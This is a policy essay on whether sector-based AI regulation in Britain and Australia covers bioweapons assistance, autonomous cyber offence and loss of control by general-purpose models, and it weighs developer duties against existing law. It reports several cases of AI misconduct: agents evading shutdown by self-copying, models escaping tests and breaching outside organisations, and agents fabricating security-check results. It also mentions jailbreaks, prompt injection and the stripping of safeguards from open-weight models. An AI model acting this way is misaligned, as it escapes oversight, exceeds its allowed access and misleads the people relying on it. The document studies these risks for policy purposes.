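# General-purpose AI models under sector-based regulation: gaps in the rules on bioweapons assistance, autonomous cyber offence and loss of control

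## Sector rules, general-purpose models and the three risks

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer program that can do many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software, summarising scientific papers and answering customers' questions. Companies can build one model into many different products. Few governments have passed a law specifically about these models. More rely on sector-based regulation, in which rules and regulators are organised by field of activity, so the medicines agency deals with AI in medicine and the banking supervisor deals with AI in banks. Britain and Australia both take this approach, although Australia's government announced mandatory guardrails in November 2026, eleven months after rejecting them.

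Sector-based regulation applies to a model at the point of use. Three risks arise earlier, from the model's capabilities: it may help someone make a biological weapon, it may carry out most of a cyber attack itself, or people may lose the ability to direct and stop it. Whether sector rules cover these risks depends on which stages, from training to use, the law applies to and who controls what at each stage.

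### From model to application

The chain starts with the developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides on its safeguards and release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes this work in stages. First, the developer gathers and filters data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others until the model behaves more or less as intended. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organisations attempt it.

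Those few developers make the decisions that matter most for these risks. They choose whether to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, which requests the model should refuse, and whether and how to release it. A developer may keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

A model becomes a product once someone adds an interface, filters and perhaps access to the web or a company's files. ChatGPT, for example, is the system OpenAI built around GPT-5 and several other models. An application is a particular use of a model, such as a diagnostic tool or a trading assistant. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, but the developer and deployer are often separate firms. The deployer sets the purpose,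 writes the standing instructions, and decides which records and controls the model can access and when a person must approve its output. Users decide what to ask for. They have no say in training, but some still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Real supply chains are more complicated. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes firms in the middle that retrain a model for a special field or build it into larger software, which makes it hard to tell whose change caused a fault. The paper contrasts this with task-specific AI, such as a program that scores loan applications, whose developers know what it is for, often work alongside the customer, and can foresee most of what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, while the deployer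 knows the use but usually knows little about the training.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training determines a model's dangerous capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that they are not visible in any single application. A deployer can block a capability in its own product but cannot remove it from the model that the developer supplies to everyone else.

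Much of the policy debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each law defines them differently, some by the computing power used in training. Much of the recent worry is about AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. A person normally reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens in the world, but an agent may act before anyone has reviewed its output.

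### How a sector rule attaches

A sector rule applies to a firm or product that a regulator already oversees. A bank needs a licence, and a medical device generally needs clearance before sale. The rule is based on either an intended use, such as detecting an irregular heartbeat, or a harm the law already recognises, such as a leak of customers' data. The regulator employs people who know the field, and it can fine the firm or withdraw its permission to operate.

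Sector rules are a substantial part of how governments deal with general-purpose AI today. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Twenty-five of the documents each govern a single sector, and together they contain 97 of the 382 provisions.

Finance shows that the route works because regulators can use powers they already have, without waiting for a legislature to act. None of the five financial documents is a statute, yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 of the 21 provisions in them as enforceable, because the issuing body has powers over the firms it addresses. It has those firms on its register and contacts them routinely. A firm that disregards the guidance can expect questions at the next supervisory contact, and in the United Arab Emirates a bank that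 ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence.

The same relationship also limits what sector rules cover. A financial supervisor can regulate only financial firms, and the duties it enforces are triggered by the same events as before AI. A bank must report a suspicious transaction, a data breach or a service outage. If a model fails without causing any of these, the failure may trigger no duty, however bad its consequences. Of the 97 sector provisions, 25 apply to providers, the firms that supply the AI, and only four concern the evaluation of a general-purpose model itself. None of those four is enforceable. The count excludes defence and national security, where one would expect some of the rules on weapons, so it may understate what governments do.

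### The three risks

Bioweapons assistance means that a model helps a person make or use a biological weapon. For example, someone with modest laboratory training who keeps failing to grow a dangerous virus might describe the failure to a model and get advice that works. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more that person achieves with the model than with a search engine, textbooks and other available resources. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help.

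Autonomous cyber offence is a cyber attack in which an AI agent carries out most of the steps itself. For example, a criminal might tell an agent to steal a hospital's patient records. The agent then finds a poorly protected server, writes the code to break in and copies the files, while the criminal checks on it occasionally.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent assigned to keep a website running might copy itself to rented computers and continue operating there after its operators shut down the original. Bengio and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Expert opinion on such cases ranges from dismissing them as implausible to taking human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

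Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported nineteen events across ten test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. These events are worrying, but an agent that exceeds its instructions has not escaped control if people can still stop it. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an opinion article based on a survey of 64 experts, lists "unauthorised AI behaviour" and "loss of control" as separate threats, which seems right.

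Someone intends the harm in the virus and hospital examples, but nobody does in the website example. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they sort risks into malicious use and malfunction. It matters for law because punishment requires an offender. The prospect of prison may deter a hacker, but it has no effect on a program that malfunctions.

The three risks do not divide neatly according to whether the user is malicious. Somebody could deliberately instruct a system to evade its operators. An agent could break into a computer that nobody told it to attack. An outsider can also hijack an honest user's agent by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. A law on cyber attacks that presupposes a malicious user therefore covers only some attacks.

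### Three questions for any law

Laws that touch these risks differ so much in form that comparing them is awkward. Three questions make it easier.

1. Whom does the law bind? The developer can change the model, the deployer can change the application, and the user can change only their own conduct. Some laws bind people outside the chain altogether, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA.
2. When does the duty start? It may start during training, at release, when an application goes on sale, or after someone has come to harm. Developers also use models inside their own companies, and a duty that begins at sale leaves that use out.
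3. Who enforces it, and with what powers? A government can have skilled testers who lack any authority over the firms whose models they test.

Evaluators can test a model for a capability before release, but a ban on a use applies only after someone has misused the model. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

South Korea's 2026 guidelines on AI in finance, for example, apply to financial companies but not to developers. A company must report to the financial supervisor when an AI incident that could grow into a risk to the financial system has occurred or may occur. It must do so "immediately", but the guidelines set no fixed deadline and state no consequence for failing to report.

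### One model, three regulators

In a hypothetical case, a developer supplies the same model to three customers. A manufacturer puts it in a hospital monitor that turns heart readings into warnings for nurses. An airline's maintenance contractor uses it to tell engineers which inspection a fault code calls for. A bank uses it for its help desk chat. The case leaves out most of the detail of device, aviation and banking law, but its outline is realistic.

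The device regulator starts with the purpose that the manufacturer claims for the monitor. It asks how often the monitor misses a dangerous heart rhythm, how often it raises a false alarm, how it handles a noisy signal, and whether the manufacturer follows up faults after sale. The aviation regulator looks at the work on the aircraft, asking whether the tool leads the engineer to the current approved procedure and whether a qualified person checks the job and signs for it. The bank's supervisor checks whether customers get correct information about fees and loans, whether account data stays private, and whether the help desk keeps running when an outside supplier fails.

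These are sensible questions, and each regulator is probably the best body to ask them. But suppose the model can also give the advice that the would-be virus grower needed. The heart monitor has nowhere to type such a request, so the device regulator could examine it for years without discovering this ability. The maintenance tool does take questions, but they come from engineers and concern aircraft. A bank customer could in principle type anything, and the banking supervisor might object if the help desk answered such a request. The bank would then add a filter, but the model would remain just as capable everywhere else.

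Even if one of the three regulators did ask, it would not help much. Refusing to clear the heart monitor would punish the manufacturer and deprive patients of a device, but the person who wanted the virus could still use the developer's own chat service, or download the model if it was open-weight. The same holds for the other two risks. None of the regulators has reason to find out whether the model, given different tools and a different goal, could break into a network or resist being switched off.

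In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority regulates aircraft. A September 2025 article in The Strategist describes each agency as best placed to deal with AI in its own field, but argues that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI itself. The article advocates rules that apply to AI developers, so it presents one side of the debate.

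Other laws may cover what the three sector regimes leave out. Criminal law applies to the person who makes a weapon, whichever model that person consulted, and other rules cover dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that handle them. Wang and colleagues trace the path to a biological weapon from a malicious intention through an idea, a genome on a computer and a live organism to its release, and note that each step needs knowledge, materials or equipment that may be hard to get. The three regulators' silence about weapons may matter little if those barriers hold when a model supplies the knowledge, but it matters a good deal if the missing knowledge was the main barrier.

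### Mandatory guardrails and voluntary commitments

Where sector rules do not cover the model, a government can impose a mandatory guardrail, which is a legal safety duty with a penalty for breach, or rely on voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that the developer can change without breaking any law. The best-known commitments are safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer says which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They describe risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes are starting to make parts of it mandatory.

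A voluntary commitment and a guardrail can have identical content. A developer might promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and a statute might require the same test. The difference matters when the developer wants to skip the test because a competitor is about to launch or the test has become expensive. A developer that made only a voluntary commitment can publish a new version of its framework without the test and may lose some trust, while one bound by a guardrail has to answer to an authority that can impose a penalty.

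In practice, some documents fall between binding and voluntary. A Japanese expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it creates no enforceable duty. Firms that want government contracts have good reason to comply. Conversely, binding law can require reporting without setting a time limit, and then, as Schwab and colleagues observe, it is never clear when a firm has broken the duty.

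## The case for relying on existing law and sector regulators

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that a government may need neither mandatory guardrails nor voluntary commitments, because a model harms nobody until somebody uses it and most uses already have rules. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a clerk or a program rejected the applicant, and so does a fraudster who drafts letters with a chatbot. Lawyers call such rules technology-neutral because they apply to conduct or its results, regardless of the tool used. On this view, a government should give its regulators the staff and powers to enforce existing law, and pass new law only where it finds a gap.

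Javaan Chahl, professor of sensor systems at the University of South Australia, defended relying on existing law in expert comments published by the Science Media Centre as *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025). He thinks that a definition of AI precise enough for a court would almost inevitably catch ordinary software, and that "we must distinguish the tool from the intent". Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made a related point in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked him how Britain manages risk at the design and development stage, he replied that the government regulates better when it can talk about particular risks and harms, and that developers already have to obey existing law, including privacy law.

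### Why a general-purpose model is hard to regulate

Wang and colleagues make this argument in detail, starting with task-specific AI. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help someone make decisions about people. They raise the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, so a legislature can write one set of rules for all of them. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but no single regulatory aim covers all the risks it raises. It might also write children's stories with unsuitable material, draft legal documents that invent facts or expose a client's secrets, or write software with security holes.

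A law aimed at the model therefore has to rest on what its uses have in common, which is mostly technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these measures because they are easy to check, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor stand-ins for harm. A law covering every model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would miss a misinformation bot trained with less computation, and it could cover a climate model that needed that much. It would also become less effective over time, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

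Developers might also design around the threshold. Wang and colleagues cite as a precedent the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. They got the traits they wanted without falling under the law, although the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones it covered.

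General-purpose models are also harder to test than single-purpose programs. An evaluator can check a loan-scoring program against past borrowers whose repayment record the lender knows, but most of what people ask a general-purpose model has no known answer to check against. A deployer's retraining or instructions can also change the results. Wang and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047 on this ground. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They argue that harm depends heavily on users and organisations, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

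The testing objection seems weaker for these three risks than for most others. The quality of a model's legal advice depends heavily on the law firm using it, but an agent's ability to break into a well-defended network depends more on the agent and its tools, and an attacker will pick whatever set-up works best. If the agent succeeds in a test, that shows it can break in, whatever anyone later builds. Evaluators learn less from a failure, because somebody may find better instructions or tools, so the objection about variable results still applies in that case.

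Courts generally hold a firm liable only for harm it could foresee, so telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people arrange by phone. The supplier of a part is usually liable if the part itself was defective, but that rule assumes the part stays separate from the finished product. That assumption fails when firms in the middle of the supply chain retrain a model, which makes lawsuits longer and more expensive. Wang and colleagues nonetheless oppose exempting developers, who keep control over the systems they release and on whom everyone downstream depends.

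Proponents of this approach generally recommend regulating AI's applications and consequences. Copyright, defamation and weapons control each have their own doctrines and specialists, and a single AI law could push those specialists aside. This argument is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI in banks, clinics and law firms, and the experience of financial supervisors supports it.

### Britain's principles and its missing bill

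Britain's Conservative government set out this approach in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave existing regulators principles to apply in their own fields, including safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. It created no new AI regulator and at first did not legally require existing ones to follow the principles. The lack of a legal duty still bothers some supporters of the approach. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one peer backed a short law that would oblige regulators to adopt shared principles.

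In its first King's Speech, the list of laws a government plans to pass, the Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Some 20 months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article that favours a cross-sector law, criticised the government for publishing neither a bill nor a consultation. By then the technology minister had lowered expectations, telling lawmakers in December 2025 that she expected specific legislation on emerging problems and no overarching AI bill in the next session, as Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*.

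Britain still regulates AI by how people use it. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* names the privacy, competition and communications regulators as the main ones. The AI Security Institute tests many frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. Narayan said in August 2026 that binding rules could follow if those agreements stopped protecting the public.

Pressure grew in September, when Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible. The definition avoids the problem of technical stand-ins by referring directly to a dangerous ability, but an official would have to judge whether a system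 has that ability, ideally before anyone finishes building it. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked that month for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It cited the scale and seriousness of the threats that AI systems pose to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In November, the Commons committee on business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Its proposals include a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute and safeguards that apply while developers are still building a system, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for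 an AI Safety and Security*.

Ministers' answers have been unclear. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. At Labour's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In a speech on 12 October, covered by ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

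By the end of November the government had not brought forward a frontier AI bill. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement on Prime Minister Andy Burnham's appearance before senior MPs on 30 November, sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree on. People could step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check developers' work, and bad actors would not get hold of the technology. At least the second and third cover what developers do before, and regardless of, any particular use. At home, though, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. His government now accepts much of the case for upstream safeguards but has not yet written them into British law.

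### Australia's gap analysis

In 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, argued in 2025 that it should pause the guardrails and carry out a gap analysis first. This means checking which of the harms that AI might cause are already covered by existing law, and legislating only for the rest. Even for those, the Commission preferred technology-neutral rules and regarded AI-specific ones as a last resort. It reasoned that a second rule against a harm the law already forbids costs firms money without protecting anyone further, and that if the rule makes firms slower to adopt AI, the country loses some of the productivity it hoped to gain.

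The Australian Government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 largely followed this advice. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, describes existing law as largely technology-neutral and leaves each agency responsible for AI harms in its own field. The government wrote that regulators "remain best placed to assess AI uses and harms in their specific sectors". Regulators are to report gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to regulate further if necessary. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the plan, arguing that building on existing law helps avoid the gaps and overlaps that new technology laws often produce.

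A gap analysis can miss harms that it doesn't list, and in Australia departments did much of the analysis by reviewing their own laws. The Treasury examined consumer law and found that buyers of AI products have the same protections as buyers of other products, though minor points needed clarifying. The health department reviewed health regulation, and the medicines regulator reviewed medical software. Each could review its own area well and still miss a danger that no department's law covers. The Home Affairs department coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, so someone in government was thinking about biological weapons, but this coordination is policy work and gives no one the power to tell a developer what to do.

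The government asked the institute to work on both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses a system. Only the downstream harms had regulators. In its April 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models, among other work, and confirmed that the institute "will not be a regulator". If its testers found a model that could help with a weapon, they could tell ministers and the existing agencies, who would then have to look for a law that applied.

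The plan soon drew criticism. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared it to regulating "drones with road rules". She was concerned that agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, called reliance on older legislation "a structural gamble" because some risks affect privacy, competition, employment and national security at once. The government kept to the plan until it reversed course in November 2026.

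### Compliance costs and public trust

Much of the case against guardrails rests on their cost, but those making it offer surprisingly few measurements. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, quoted by IDM, said that the Australian plan reduces the compliance burden on companies, although they will still need to govern their use of AI. The firm gave no figure for the saving in that remark, and the government gives none in the plan's safety chapter. Economists can estimate what AI might add to an economy, but those estimates are little help in working out how much of that gain a particular safety duty would take away.

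Critics of the light approach answer that mistrust also holds back adoption. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs argue that Britain will benefit only if AI spreads through the economy, and that it won't spread if people distrust it. The committee calculated from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Opponents of regulation could quote the same number, since both sides want adoption but disagree about what holds it back. The Australian government itself wrote in the plan that nobody can seize the opportunities of AI "if people do not trust it".

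Farida Akhtar, a finance lecturer at Macquarie University, reported in the Science Media Centre comments that her group's research on automated financial advice found that anxiety about privacy and cyber security, and confusion about who is liable, discourage continued use, especially among people with little financial or digital skill. The Australian plan cites a survey in which businesses were also unsure about liability. Both findings support clearer rules, but mostly for applications. Someone choosing an investment app is probably not wondering whether the underlying model could help grow a virus. The trust argument for duties on frontier developers therefore has to rely on more recent events, such as agents breaking out of test environments, which the committee does cite. It is still unclear how far these events have changed anyone's decision to use AI.

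The cost argument also depends on who pays. A guardrail on every high-risk use would reach hospitals, employers and small software firms, many of which have no compliance staff. A duty to test frontier models would fall directly on the few companies that can afford to train one, though they might pass on the expense or release their models later in a small market such as Australia. Still, the Productivity Commission's worry about slow adoption applies much more to guardrails on high-risk uses than to a testing duty for frontier models.

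### Harm without a regulated use

The weakest part of this position is its first assumption, that serious harm comes from a use that some regulator or court already watches. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq attributes those breaches to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, which left supposedly closed tests connected to the internet. The harm came from the developers' own work. No bank, hospital or airline had deployed the models for the task in question, so there was no application for a sector regulator to examine.

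Defenders of existing law can reply that it still applies. A company that damages someone else's computers may have to pay for the damage, and prosecutors can charge people who intend a break-in. This is a fair answer for harm that money can repair and offenders a court can reach. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because compensation after an attack would be nearly meaningless.

Narayan goes further, claiming that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his two reasons: the country lacks the energy and data centres, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the owner generally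 has to sue, and copyright law does not limit which models a developer with licences may train.

Copyright law also applies only within national borders. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. A developer can train a model abroad and sell access to it in Britain, and Narayan himself said in October that much of the technology Britain will depend on comes from elsewhere. Even a copyright law that worked perfectly would protect photographers and authors, but it would not stop a developer that had paid for its training material from selling a model that could design a pathogen.

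Wang and colleagues do not make the assumption that Narayan's defence needs. Having argued for regulating uses, they allow rules on the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions:

1. Technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of regulating outweigh the harms of doing so.

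Their model is nuclear safety, where no one would rely on lawsuits after a meltdown. They list the use of AI to create biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced AI as catastrophic harms, and say that concern about such dangers calls for technology-specific rules in advance. They also want regulators to revise any threshold as evidence changes. Their case against model-level regulation, one of the most careful, therefore has an exception for two of the three risks discussed here. They don't include cyber attack among their examples, perhaps because victims can often recover from one, though that distinction would be weaker if an attack disabled a hospital network or a power grid for a long time.

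### Guarding laboratories and networks

Supporters of existing law can also make a good argument that governments can regulate the physical resources or networks needed to cause harm, even where no regulator oversees the model. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators list the barriers at each step towards a harm, find out which existing laws depend on them, and ask whether AI weakens those barriers. On the path to a biological weapon, governments can license researchers who work with dangerous pathogens, inspect their laboratories and require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers probably hold even if a model makes the knowledge easier to get.

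They also describe how AI could weaken the barriers. It might merge several steps into one, make slow and expensive work faster and cheaper, or find a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls. The last possibility would weaken the reply most, because the weapon-maker would bypass the controls on listed materials.

The equivalent for cyber attacks is to strengthen the targets. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also uses frontier models to defend its own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Narayan as saying that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to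 eight, and that officials had used frontier models to find more than 400 software flaws in public systems. Better defence helps against every attacker, including one using a foreign model beyond the reach of British law.

Sector regulation works only where someone has put it in place. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an attack in November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled it. The government had so far promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services. It also plans amendments on loss of control and on reporting near misses, but Polo warned that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims. An operator can report that an agent got in, but it usually cannot explain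 why the agent left its test environment or confirm that the developer has fixed the cause.

This reply is weakest on loss of control. Secure networks would limit where a runaway agent could go and how much damage it could do. But stopping the agent at the source depends on the developer, which runs the model, holds the records of its behaviour and decides whether to keep training it. Rules for hospitals or power companies do not govern any of this.

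## The case for legal duties on model developers

People who want legal duties on developers start from where a dangerous capability comes from. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training largely determines what a model can do, including anything dangerous.
2. Every product built on the model inherits those abilities.
3. Only the developer can measure the abilities properly and limit them for every customer at once.
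4. Serious harm may come before anyone puts the model to a use that a regulator oversees.

Supporters of legal duties conclude that the developer should have to test the model and limit its dangerous abilities, whatever its customers plan to do with it. They want a statute to require this, so that a developer cannot drop the duty under commercial pressure. Those who defend voluntary commitments can accept all four steps of the argument and still deny that a statute is necessary, while other opponents reject one of the steps.

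### Where opponents disagree

Even some people who favour developer duties qualify the claim about training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that the same model often performs better when it has more computing time to work on a question, and that tools and surrounding software also add to its abilities. They still think that if a model develops a tendency to deceive people, it will probably do so during training, and that users will hardly be able to detect it. They argue that a rule on use makes little sense when the danger is that the system might defraud or blackmail its own user.

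Few people dispute that a product built on an unaltered model inherits the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues identify a real exception in firms that retrain a model, because the retrained version may have abilities or faults that the developer never saw. An inherited ability also does no harm in a heart monitor that accepts no questions. Advocates of developer duties can concede this, since a would-be weapon-maker will choose whichever product gives the easiest access.

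Wang and colleagues also argue that testing a model alone reveals little about harm, which counts against the claim about measurement. That claim is also too strong because outsiders can measure a good deal if the developer gives them access. Britain's AI Security Institute found several ways around the refusals built into OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). But the institute could not retrain GPT-5 or withdraw it from sale, and a tester without the developer's cooperation would have learned less.

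Australian law requires power and water companies to identify material risks to their operations, including risks from suppliers. The charity Good Ancestors argues in *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) that companies cannot do this for an AI model unless the developer discloses its test results and the model's known weaknesses. Telecommunications equipment comes with specifications that a buyer can check, but AI models have no equivalent. Without that disclosure, a minister deciding whether to restrict a risky supplier would lack the same information.

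Even the developer of an open-weight model loses control of its safeguards at release. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on Australia's cyber security strategy, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from such models. Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. Any measures the developer takes against a dangerous ability therefore have to come before release.

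The Productivity Commission and Narayan both reject the last step, at least in practice, because they expect the law to deal with harms as they appear in particular uses. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to fit into that view. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a foreign government that steals a developer's secret training methods and uses them to build its own powerful models, which could happen even if no customer had ever used the original model.

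Greg Sadler, lead author of the survey described below, compares making businesses responsible for risks inside a model to telling drivers to install their own airbags. The comparison works well for an ability that is the same in every product, but less well when a deployer causes the fault by giving an agent access to records it did not need. Most advocates would therefore keep some duties on deployers.

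Developer duties may also be cheaper overall than broad rules on use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or services such as banking and health care. As they read the bill, a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They count only five to ten American companies that develop frontier systems, so a law limited to those companies would place no duties on nearly all other businesses.

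### The AI Legislation Stress Test

In August 2025 Good Ancestors published an attempt at the gap analysis that the Productivity Commission had called for. Its AI Legislation Stress Test, by Sadler, Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn, surveyed 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They assessed five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions:** an agent pursues the user's goal incompetently, for example by inventing the results of a security check.
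- **Unauthorised agent actions:** an agent competently does something the user never wanted, such as breaking into a confidential database to complete some market research.
- **Open-weight misuse:** someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model and uses it to cause harm.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model makes it easier for more people to carry out a cyber attack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
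- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or gets round the measures containing it.

The study's method comes from Britain's National Risk Assessment, in which the government compares very different emergencies by likelihood and impact. Each expert estimated how likely a threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (roughly nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost) in Australia within five years. They then estimated how severe the harm would be if it happened, and rated how adequate the government's current measures were.

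Good Ancestors reports the share of experts who supported each result. In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least 55 per cent, "high impact" means at least 41 deaths, 81 casualties or A$200 million in cost, and "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion in cost.

| Threat | Measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely | High impact if it occurs | Catastrophic if it occurs |
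|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

In overall estimates reported in The Strategist, the group put the likelihood of harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 40 to 50 per cent over five years, with "severe" consequences of 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage a year. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and the median expert expected a catastrophe if it happened. According to the article, losing control of an AI system is comparable in both likelihood and consequence to a pandemic, as rated by the British government.

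### How the authors ranked the threats afterwards

The summaries differ on which threat comes first. The press release of 19 August 2025 listed access to dangerous capabilities as the experts' top policy priority, as did an article in The Strategist on 10 September. Between those dates, Good Ancestors' submission on cyber security emphasised open-weight misuse and unreliable agents as the most likely threats and loss of control as the most dangerous. By April 2026, Good Ancestors was citing only the overall range of 78 to 93 per cent of experts who considered government measures inadequate.

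These rankings are compatible because they measure different things. Dangerous capabilities have the largest share of "high impact" ratings, by three points, and a much higher estimated likelihood than loss of control. They do not rank first for likelihood, and more experts expected a catastrophe from loss of control than from dangerous capabilities. Still, it is reasonable to give priority to a threat that scores fairly high on both likelihood and impact.

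Still, which risk is ranked first affects which law looks most urgent. If it is unreliable agents, sector regulators can address much of the risk, since a hospital or bank can check an agent's output before relying on it. The case for duties on developers is much stronger if dangerous capabilities or loss of control come first. Australians for AI Safety acknowledged in the press release that the government's existing approach could address some of the threats with enough money and coordination.

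### What the survey can show

Good Ancestors describes the experts' fields and kinds of employer, but does not explain in the press release or the cyber security submission how it recruited them. People who already worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation to a survey on AI threats. Good Ancestors also had a position on the issue, since it helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, which had campaigned for an Australian AI Act before the 2025 federal election (Australians for AI Safety, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*). None of this makes the answers wrong, but the 93 per cent figure cannot be assumed to hold for Australia's experts as a whole.

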